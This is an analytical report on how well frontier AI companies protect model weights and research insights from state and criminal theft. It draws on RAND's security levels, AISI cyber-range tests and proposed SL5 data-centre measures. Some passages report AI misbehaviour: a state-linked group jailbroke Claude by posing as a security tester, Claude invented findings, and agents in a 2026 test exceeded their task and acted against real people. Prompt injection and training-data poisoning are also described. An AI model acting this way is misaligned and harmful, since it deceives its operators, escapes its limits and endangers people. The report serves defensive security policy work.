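udn's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高* identifies Brianna Rosen, who gave a similar rating under her own name, as research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Her study of both companies' security gives her opinion weight, but if she and the unnamed people relied on the same assessments, their ratings amount to a single piece of evidence.

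Gupta reports that Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to keep working together on the problem. This statement neither confirms nor disputes the rating. Gupta gives no response from OpenAI, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters.

The rating is easier to believe for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Anthropic's own standard excludes from its scope some of the insiders that an SL3 company should stop. This fits a position just below SL3. OpenAI has made no comparable public admission.

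Comparing the new rating with Jeffrey's guess of SL2 to SL3 suggests that the leading companies have risen by less than one level in almost three years. The comparison is weak evidence of a trend, because different people made the two judgements with different information. The levels are also broad, so a company could make large improvements without reaching the next one. Anthropic has not reached SL4 itself, but its policy now names that level in its recommendations for the whole industry, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

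### What Google, Meta and xAI disclose

The public knows less about the other leading developers. In February 2025 Google DeepMind published a new version of its safety framework, which recommends security levels from SL2 to SL4, based on RAND's, for models that reach certain dangerous abilities. These recommendations show what Google thinks future models will need, but they don't show how well the company is defended now.

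Meta published a framework the same month. Meta promised that if a model posed a critical risk, the company would restrict access to a small number of experts and protect the model from theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition lets Meta decide how much security it can afford.

In August 2025 xAI, which makes Grok, made the stronger claim that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. If so, xAI was at about SL3. But xAI was judging itself and published no outside test with the claim, so the claim is weaker evidence than Anthropic's admissions.

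### Thefts from OpenAI and Google

Early in 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. In July 2024 the New York Times reported the break-in and said the intruder had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The company told its staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because the intruder had taken no customer data and executives believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

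If the executives were right, an attacker much weaker than a state stole insights from a leading AI company. The weights apparently stayed safe, which fits the idea that a company can protect weights and insights to different levels. The case also shows how incomplete the public record of incidents can be. When Jeffrey gave his rating in February 2024, OpenAI had known about the break-in for about a year without it becoming public.

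An employee carried out the theft at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to US prosecutors. The files concerned the chips and software behind Google's AI supercomputers. During this time he was setting up an AI company in China. Google found most of the uploads only around the start of 2024, after he had resigned.

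In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage, each carrying a maximum of 15 years in prison, and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The verdict therefore connects the theft to a state's interests, but it doesn't establish that an intelligence service recruited Ding or gave him orders.

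Ding was an insider with a valid login, so Google's protection of these files in 2022 and 2023 was below what SL3 requires. Google had far more experience with security than any young AI company. However, both thefts happened several years ago, so they provide little evidence of how the companies would do today, and neither involved model weights.

### How far short the companies are

Public evidence supports a rating of about SL3, or slightly lower, for Anthropic's protection of its weights. The same rating is plausible for OpenAI, but there is too little evidence to rate other companies with confidence. A company at SL3 is one level below what it needs to defend against a routine state operation (OC4) and two levels below what it needs against a top-priority one (OC5). A company just below SL3 may also be vulnerable to the best criminal groups.

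The shortfall may be larger for insights. A company that protects them only to ISL2, as in the RAND team's example, is two levels short against a routine state operation and three levels short against a top-priority one.

Falling short of a security level doesn't make theft certain, because a state may not try or may make a mistake. The danger therefore also depends on how likely a theft is in a given year, which no source has measured. The closest thing to an estimate comes from an unnamed security expert whom Aschenbrenner quotes in Situational Awareness. The expert, who gave no time period, thought that if China made stealing the most advanced model its top priority, it would probably succeed even against a private company's all-out defence, and that only something like a government project could reduce the chance to below 10%.

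Without a measured figure, we can still calculate what different assumptions would imply. If the chance of a theft is 10% a year, the chance of getting through one year without a theft is 90%. The chance of getting through three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves about a 27% chance of at least one theft. The table repeats this calculation for other assumed risks.

| Assumed risk of theft in one year | Risk over three years | Risk over five years |
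|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 30% | 66% | 83% |
| 50% | 88% | 97% |

Risk accumulates from year to year, so a company would have to keep its yearly risk below about 3.5% to keep its risk over three years below 10%.

The table assumes the yearly risk stays the same and one year's result doesn't affect the next. In practice, a company may improve its defences, or a state may make it a higher priority. Uncertainty about the yearly risk also changes the result. Someone who thinks 10% and 50% are equally likely has an average estimate of 30% for the first year. Over three years, those risks become 27% and 88%, so their estimate should be the average, about 57%, rather than the 66% the table gives for a steady 30%.

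A state that wants a leading model may not mind which company it comes from. If three companies each had an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen each year, the chance of at least one theft within three years would be about 61%. The companies share suppliers and attackers, so thefts would tend to happen together, and the real figure would probably be somewhat lower, though still higher than the risk at any one company.

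## How AI systems that can hack change the balance

States have had far more skilled people than criminal groups, but AI models can now do some of those people's work. A security rating based on human attackers may therefore be too high. If ten professionals with good AI tools can do what once took 50, a system that used to stop OC3 groups may no longer stop them, even though its defences are the same. Past break-ins, such as those by Lapsus$ in 2022, are also misleading, because the attackers had no such tools.

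In 2024 the best AI models could barely complete beginner-level hacking exercises, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. No model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. These exercises typically require at least ten years' experience, and in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

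### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Exercises like these test one skill at a time, but a real attack combines many. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four zones. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May 2026 a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Some of the improvement could be luck, because with so few attempts, two equally good versions would produce a gap this large in the later one's favour more than one time in ten.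 But the later version was also the first model to finish a second simulation, an attack on industrial equipment.

The network had no active defenders and lacked protective software that many companies use. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Leading AI companies don't fit that description, but some of their suppliers may.

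Attackers can also get better results by paying for more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the study that introduced the simulation, found that models got further the more computing power they used, with no sign of levelling off. Each doubling added roughly the same amount of progress. A rich attacker therefore keeps an advantage over a poor one, though it has to spend more and more for each further step.

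### How quickly the ability is growing

AISI also estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Doubling every 8 months multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by almost six.

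Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, was 16 minutes. At one doubling every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

Six tasks are too few to establish a new trend, and AISI had timed human experts on only a few of them. The tasks are also self-contained, so they leave out much of what a spy has to do, such as staying hidden for months. AISI has said it doesn't know whether the jump was a one-off or the start of faster growth. The best models now succeed so often that the tests can barely measure their ability.

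### A harder test in December 2026

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much better defended network called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had no deliberate weaknesses for a model to find, unlike The Last Ones. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI company more closely. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without being told how.

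AISI spent five months building a hardened cyber range, a network for testing how well AI models can hack. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

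On RAND's scale, an amateur at OC1 has several days and up to $1,000. Five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $840 and take a little over three days, within both limits. The amateur would still need a way into the network and a model without its safeguards, which AISI had switched off for the test.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first, although they still had no logins.

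AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This fairly describes what the models can do, since better tools or a human guide could improve their results. But they might do worse against a real company, where somebody may be watching for attacks.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security, wrote that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

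Models are also starting to find zero-days, which states have been more likely than criminals to stockpile. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular sells security tests to AI companies, so it benefits when such tests look important. But it is reporting the flaws to the products' makers, who can check whether they are real.

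### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the clearest public case of a state-linked group using AI to hack. In mid-September 2025 the company detected suspicious use of Claude, which it later attributed with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

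The operators got around Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm testing defences, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Claude then carried out 80–90% of the operation, from exploring the targets' networks to preparing stolen data for removal, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

The group broke into only a small number of its targets. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which reduced the labour they saved.

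If AI does 80–90% of the work, ten people could in principle do the work of 50 to 100, which would give an OC3 team nearly the manpower of an OC4 operation. The real gain was probably smaller, because the remaining work included choosing targets and judging results, which may take the most skill. The percentage is also Anthropic's own estimate, and the company benefits from a reputation for powerful models.

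The group used a commercial model, so the model's developer could see what the group was doing. A state with its own copy of the weights could avoid this, which makes a model that is good at hacking more attractive to steal. The state could then use the stolen model to attack another company.

AI-assisted attacks have also targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post. The newspaper doesn't say who was responsible, so these cases add little to the evidence about states.

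### Why weaker attackers may gain most

States already employ experts, so an expert-level model adds less to their skills than to those of a criminal group with no experts. Open-weight models matter most to such groups because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

In July 2026 the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones on hacking tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. For most of 2025 they had been 6 to 10 months behind. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, reached the same conclusion. On The Last Ones, a longer test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model from November 2025. A full attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

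If that lag holds, models as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, will be free to download between January and April 2027. The NCSC also expects them in 2027. But the lag may be longer for the hardest hacking tasks. AISI warned that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, the newer open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

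States would gain in a different way, because AI could let them run more operations at once. A company that was too low on a state's list of targets to face an OC4 operation in 2024 might face one now. This matters less for the leading AI companies, which were probably near the top of the list already, than for the many smaller firms that supply them.

AI helps much less with some of the other things states can do. It can help write a convincing message to an employee, but it can't order a telephone company to hand over its traffic or get a trained agent through years of job interviews and promotions. Criminals with AI may therefore catch up with states in software attacks but remain far behind in these other areas.

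### Why defenders may gain more

Defenders can use the same models, and they already have their source code and network plans. They can also test their systems openly, while an intruder has to stay hidden. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several leading models to look for flaws in a test version of their research platform. They found and fixed a previously unknown mistake in its cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

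Developers can also give defenders a head start. Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only to a group of defensive partners, through Project Glasswing, according to the security firm Airbus Protect (2026). AI companies have the longest head start because they can use a new model on their own systems before anyone outside has it.

Safeguards help to preserve that lead. OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into answering forbidden hacking requests. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. At Astra's rate, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer, if each attempt were independent. But OpenAI can notice repeated attempts and restrict the account, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do.

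Better defence could hurt states in particular. If software makers use AI to search their products thoroughly, they may find and fix some of the stockpiled zero-days that set states apart from criminals.

However, finding a flaw doesn't protect an organisation until it installs the fix. *AI Security Priorities* points out that cost, limited staff and the difficulty of fitting a fix into existing systems can delay or prevent this. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and to take systems offline if they can't update or monitor them. A large AI company might manage this on its own servers, but it can't do it for every supplier.

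### What evidence would decide

Most public evidence is about attack. AISI's two simulated networks had nobody defending them, so tests on them can't show which side gains more from AI. A better experiment would run the same attack against a network with a human security team, then against one whose team also has the best AI tools. If the attacker's success rate fell sharply when the team had those tools, that would support the view that defenders gain more.

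It would also help to know how many flaws there are. Suppose a system has ten flaws and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each one. The attacker then has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. If the defender first fixes 90% of the flaws, one remains and the attacker's chance falls to 50%. But if the system starts with 100 flaws, fixing 90% leaves ten, and the attacker's chance is still 99.9%. These numbers are invented, but researchers could estimate the real ones by having different models search the same software separately. If the models mostly found the same flaws, there would probably be few enough for defenders to find and fix them all.

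Defenders gain if companies usually install a fix before attackers can exploit the flaw, so researchers would need to measure how long each takes, at suppliers as well as at large companies. They would also need to keep measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones, because that lag limits how long a head start can last.

Until such results exist, it seems safest to assume that AI helps attackers more against organisations that are slow to fix their systems. A leading AI company could benefit more from AI in defending its own servers than attackers do in targeting them, but it would remain exposed through its suppliers and staff.

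### AI agents as insiders

AI companies also have to monitor the AI systems they use. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, often with a login, access to internal files and permission to run programs. An agent that helps with research may have the kind of access that makes a human insider dangerous, such as the ability to read the code behind the company's techniques or use the computers that hold the company's model weights.

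An agent can cause harm without any wish to spy. An outsider could hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads and might follow. The agent could also break a rule because that is the quickest way to finish its task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in one of AISI's own hacking tests that year went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people, one of several such incidents across the sector.

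The usual precautions against insiders only partly work on AI agents. A company can't check an agent's debts or foreign contacts, and an attacker doesn't need to bribe one. The company can record everything an agent does and cut off its access at once, which is harder with a person. But it may run thousands of copies of the same model, so a trick that works on one will probably work on many. The copies also work fast enough to do a lot before anyone reads the records.

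Companies don't yet have settled methods for judging the risk that an AI system will attack the computers it runs on. *AI Security Priorities* ranks the study of how such attacks might happen among the ten most cost-effective priorities in the field. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell related services, a conflict they disclose. The risk is worth studying regardless of the ranking, because a model that can break into a hardened network from outside may need much less skill to misuse a login the company has given it.

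## What an AI company can do, and what it costs

An AI company can improve its security a good deal within a year, but defending against a state that has made the company a top-priority target requires specially built data centres and better-protected chips. In a summary of its report on model weights, RAND (2024) recommended seven measures for leading companies to take immediately. None was in wide use in May 2024, though RAND thought all were feasible within a year. Only some information about their adoption since then is public, and most of the detail comes from Anthropic.

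### Measures for the first year

A company would start by finding every copy of the weights and moving them to a few systems that it can watch closely. This helps against every kind of attacker, because any thief will look for the worst-guarded copy. A year after RAND's report, Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project working out how AI companies could reach SL5.

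Some extra copies of a model are hard to avoid. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, reports that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks. Companies therefore save checkpoints, snapshots of the model from which training can restart. A thief could use a checkpoint much as they would use the finished weights. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends guarding checkpoint storage as strictly as a company's most sensitive systems.

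Next, the company would reduce the number of people who can reach the weights. As an invented example, suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing them or helping a thief. With 1,000 such people, the annual chance of at least one theft is about 63%. With 50, it is about 5%. A state would concentrate on the remaining 50, so the benefit against a state would be smaller than these figures suggest. The benefit would be larger against criminals who buy whatever stolen logins are for sale. The public doesn't know how many people have access at any leading company, and Anthropic's staff and critics disagree about how many people to count at its cloud providers.

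Most people who work with a model never need to copy its weights. RAND points out that a company can build interfaces that let them use the weights without reading them freely. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data and its two-person approvals are partial steps towards such restrictions. An interface of this kind should stop an intruder who has an ordinary employee's login, as members of Lapsus$ often did, but a capable state might still find a flaw in it. Researchers who study a model's inner workings do need to read the weights, so a company can't remove direct access entirely.

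An insider programme combines what the security, personnel and legal departments know about an employee. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces US government guidance that long-running resentment and conflicts with colleagues often precede insider crimes. These programmes work best against a disgruntled employee acting alone, since a state-trained agent would try not to show such signs. AI companies do not seem to have fully adopted them. Google found most of Linwei Ding's uploads only after he had resigned, and Anthropic does not promise, under its ASL-3 standard, to stop insiders with lasting access to the weights.

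RAND also recommends several layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. If an intruder has a 20% chance of getting past each of three independent layers, the chance of getting past all three is 0.8%. But if the same stolen administrator login opens all three, the chance is still 20%. Layers helped other companies resist Lapsus$, and they also slow a state down, giving defenders more chances to notice it.

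Once these defences are in place, the company can hire outsiders to attack them and find weak points that a criminal group might use. Such tests help less against a state, whose operations are much larger than any test. METR's test at Anthropic shows that the practice has some adoption, although that test did not cover the protection of weights. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND report, runs the testing company Irregular, so he has an interest in recommending such tests, but a company that never tests its defences will discover their flaws only when a real intruder exploits them.

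### Keeping weights encrypted in use

The last of RAND's seven measures, confidential computing, depends most on outside suppliers. Companies commonly encrypt stored weights, but an ordinary processor has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the server can then copy them. With confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted in memory, and only a sealed-off part of the hardware can read them. According to NVIDIA, the hardware has to prove that it is running approved software before the company releases the decryption key.

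Confidential computing is most useful when an AI company rents its servers. It protects the weights from an intruder who has taken over the server's main software, and from a dishonest technician at the cloud company who works through that software. It offers less protection against someone who opens the machine. Thiergart and colleagues note that chip makers do not promise protection against physical attacks, and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the server's main processor for their protection. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak data that no single operation would leak.

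VentureBeat cites a survey that found 75% of organisations adopting confidential computing, but only 18% used it regularly and the other 57% were still running pilots. One of the survey's two sponsors was an industry group that promotes the technology. The survey covered organisations in general, so it is weak evidence about AI companies. Anthropic and Irregular have published principles for running AI models with confidential computing, which shows interest in the technology but doesn't establish that Anthropic uses it to protect its own weights.

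### What SL5 adds

A company that had taken all seven measures could still be running its best models on internet-connected servers in ordinary buildings. The SL5 Standard of March 2026 would change both. It is a first draft with 43 controls in ten families, written as additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It covers only the measures that take years to prepare, so a company would need many others. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed, but this doesn't mean they endorse all of it or that their companies will adopt it.

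The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, warns on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the present path AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

Under the standard, a company would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside this network, it would keep the weights in still more isolated areas called weight enclaves, each within a single building. An enclave would run only code that the company had tested and digitally signed. Researchers could experiment more freely in the rest of the network but could not copy the weights there. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave, and people would have to carry larger transfers between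 buildings on encrypted drives.

The company would sort its employees into five tiers by how much damage they could do. Everyone would fill in a form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company would interview people in the top two tiers, along with their references. Depending on their tier, staff might also have to report foreign contacts, give notice of travel and accept limits on where they work after leaving. Only people in the top tier could enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. A private company can't search government records as an intelligence service can, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether its checks can ever be good enough.

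The buildings would follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling would form an unbroken shell, normally without windows, and shielding would block the faint radio signals that equipment gives off. Nobody could bring in a wireless device. The racks that hold the weights would have their own shielding to weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Few criminals would try to steal a model by picking up radio signals from its servers, so this shielding is almost entirely a defence against states.

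Companies would also have to list their direct suppliers, check them regularly and make them pass the same requirements on to subcontractors. The companies would inspect important parts with methods such as X-rays, and test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. The draft treats training data as a supply too, because an attacker could plant text or images in it that later make a model misbehave. Companies would hold new data in a separate area for screening. Thiergart and colleagues concede that current screening would not catch a sophisticated attacker, so this part of SL5 depends on research that may not succeed.

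### A data centre for finished models

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart asked whether a company working at SL5 could let anyone use its models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a limited way to allow this, using a data centre that runs models but doesn't train them.

RAND's design divides the centre into strictly separate parts and joins them with data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. Designers can then examine incoming and outgoing data separately, and an intruder can't send stolen data back along an incoming link. For the most critical parts, engineers would use formal methods, which means proving mathematically that a component does what its specification requires and nothing else. Such proofs are practical only for simple components, so RAND wants each component to have as few features as possible.

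The resulting centre would be hard to attack but also hard to use, because it would have limited connections, software that rarely changed and few people allowed inside. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for a public chatbot. RAND says proven technology is enough to build one today, but it also recommends starting detailed design and prototypes, so its confidence rests on a plan that has not been tested against real attacks.

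### Why buildings and chips need years of notice

Some security measures are hard to add once a data centre is running. To shield the walls, for example, a company would have to shut down the building and move the machines out, or build another. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* therefore treats decisions made during planning and construction as part of a data centre's security, along with how it is run. If a company chooses a site without room for guarded outer zones, or shares cooling and power with less secure tenants, it may be stuck with the problem for the life of the building.

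Companies have to plan even further ahead for chips. The SL5 Standard requires AI processors that can shut out the server they sit in, encrypt everything they send to one another and resist physical tampering. The chip's designer has to include these features before sending the design to the factory. A company that waits until the chip is on sale can only choose among the features the chip already has. To get any others, it has to wait for a later generation, which may take years.

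The deadlines are therefore tight. When the task force published its draft in March 2026, the start of 2028 was about 21 months away and the end of 2029 about 45. If a company orders shielded buildings and suitable chips now, it might be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding it needs to. If it orders neither, it could not do so at any price. But a company that plans early has to pay for the buildings even if the threat never arrives.

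### Limits on outgoing data

The SL5 limit on outgoing data relies on model weights being much larger than anything else an enclave needs to send. The connection is too slow for even an undetected intruder to copy out a whole model in a useful time. Guo and Tomlinson suggest a similar limit for some high-security data centres.

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending one takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (1 billion bits) per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit (1 million bits) per second. The table also includes a larger model and two kinds of algorithmic insight: a training pipeline of about 50,000 lines of code and a note of a few pages that explains a method.

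| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 5 terabytes | 11 hours | 463 days |
| Weights of a smaller model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Training pipeline | 2 megabytes | 0.02 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Note on a training method | 10 kilobytes | Under 0.0001 seconds | 0.08 seconds |

With the slower limit, stealing weights takes months instead of an evening, but the limit makes no practical difference to stealing insights. To make sending the note take a full day, the company would have to slow the connection to less than one bit per second, too slow for almost any other use. It therefore has to protect insights by controlling who learns them, which is harder on its researchers. A company can use RAND's scale for insights to work out what it would need to stop a given attacker, but not to decide whether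 that protection is worthwhile.

Even for weights, the limit mainly delays theft. A top-priority state operation can last for years, so the attackers could wait 463 days if nobody noticed them and the model was still worth having. If they could compress the files to a tenth of their size, they would need only 46 days. The company still has to watch for small transfers that continue for weeks.

The company also has to choose a bandwidth limit it can work with. One megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 words of plain text per second, so about 400 people could receive answers at once at 50 words per second each. This might be enough for the company's own researchers, but not for a public service with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by discarding the model's intermediate reasoning and sending only final answers or summaries.

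### What existing standards leave out

Most companies prove their security by meeting a general standard such as ISO 27001, which is international, or SOC 2, an American scheme in which accountants report on a company's controls. The Foundation for American Innovation examined the most widely used standards and found that they still worked well in the environments they were written for. But they weren't written with AI training in mind, so they don't list weights or checkpoints as things to protect, and they rarely require shielding outside places that hold government secrets.

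They also assume that the most important traffic crosses the boundary between a data centre and the outside world, where security equipment can inspect it. But in AI training, thousands of chips inside the building exchange more data than ordinary inspection tools can handle. The small controllers that let administrators restart and repair servers remotely are another weak point. They work beneath the operating system, so an intruder who controls one can survive a complete reinstallation of the server's software and may be able to spread across the cluster.

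NIST's draft SP 800-239 fills some of these gaps by describing threats to AI data centres in detail, including the risks from these controllers, from several customers sharing one machine and from AI agents acting as insiders. But it covers only the computing environment, and leaves the site's outer boundary, the building, power and cooling systems, the supply chain and personnel to a related project. It lists insiders and suppliers among the threats but doesn't set out a full programme for dealing with them. States have large advantages over criminals in these areas, so a company that followed only this draft could still be vulnerable to a state.

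The draft is voluntary, and NIST took comments on it until 25 September 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein says in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the final version may be included in federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications were. Until then, each company has to choose its own measures, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare companies.

### What the company gives up

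The largest drawback of strong security may be slower research. At SL5, a researcher who wanted to try an idea that needed direct access to the weights would first have to get the code tested and signed. Thiergart warned in 2025 that dividing knowledge as strictly as secret government programmes do would make researchers prohibitively unproductive. Companies that train one model across several sites could be held back even more. Their data centres constantly exchange updates, and sending these by courier on encrypted drives would be a poor substitute. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility of exchanging updates once a day but call the idea speculative.

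Suppose a company leads its rivals by six months, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. If security measures slow its research by 10%, the company loses about 1.2 months of progress each year, a fifth of its lead. The measures are then worthwhile only if they cut the yearly chance of a theft by more than 20 percentage points. If they slow research by only 1%, a cut of more than two points is enough. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores harm to anyone outside the company, but it helps explain why a company would start with the measures that slow research least and hesitate over SL5.

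Restricting access also costs money, because customers pay AI companies to use their best models, and a model on an isolated network can't serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues argue that the most advanced models will eventually earn more by doing research inside the company than by answering customers. Isolation would then cost less than it seems to now, but if they are wrong, a company that isolates its best model will lose those customers to a competitor.

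The SL5 Standard doesn't estimate how much the buildings, chips and guards would cost. The company may also have to stop a training run to investigate an alarm, and the Foundation for American Innovation notes that the value of the lost computing time makes this decision harder. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million per day. The company would also need to pay specialists. *Applying STPA* (Comer and Young, 2026) used a method of systems analysis to plan an AI data centre that could withstand attacks by a state, and concluded that only subject experts could refine the plan accurately.

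Some staff would probably leave. AI companies employ many engineers who are not US citizens, and Thiergart thinks the companies can't replace them. She considers American security clearances too slow for the industry and doubts that leading engineers would agree to live beside a data centre in the desert. The later SL5 Standard partly addresses the concern about location by allowing offices in cities such as San Francisco, connected to the data centres by encrypted links. But those offices would need the same shielding and guards, and the drafters are not yet sure that anyone can protect such a long link from a state.

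### How security programmes fail

A company can have the right controls on paper and still be easy to steal from. Under the SL5 Standard, a company's own head of security or a site manager certifies that its buildings meet the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives any real assurance compared with a government inspection. The standard also requires tests of whether data can get out, but each company decides how often to run them. A company that tests every few years could comply and still miss a fault that appeared the week after the last test. Guo and Tomlinson raise a similar problem with traditional audits, which record a system's state on one day even though AI systems change constantly.

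Exceptions for researchers are another common weakness, because the people with the most urgent deadlines are often the ones who need the weights. A manager may let someone keep a copy on a laptop for a weekend, or start work before the background check is complete. Each exception may seem reasonable, but a single one can be enough for a thief to get the weights. A company can also exempt a whole model from SL5, because the standard lets each company decide how capable a model must be before the protection applies. Companies will be most tempted to do this when the model is making the most money.

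A company's defences may also not cover its suppliers. NXP's attackers pursued other chip companies, and a breach at a supplier helped the outsiders who reached Claude Mythos. Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured, partly because demand has pushed suppliers to work fast. An AI company can write security requirements into its contracts, but only a few firms make the chips it needs, so it has little power over one that refuses.

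## What governments can do, and the case against

An AI company might know how to protect its secrets from a state and still decide not to, because it would pay the whole cost while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Governments can change this by requiring better security, paying for some of it, or supplying help that no company can buy.

### Why companies spend too little

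In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report on model weights, gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in an American model for use in a future war. The flaw doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it.

The same reasoning applies to theft. Suppose a theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $40 billion, and that spending $4 billion a year on security would cut the yearly chance of a theft by 20 percentage points. The company would save an expected $2 billion a year, half of what it spent. Society, including the company, would save an expected $10 billion a year, more than twice the cost. These numbers are invented, but whenever outsiders bear most of the harm, some security measures will be worth their cost to society but not to the company.

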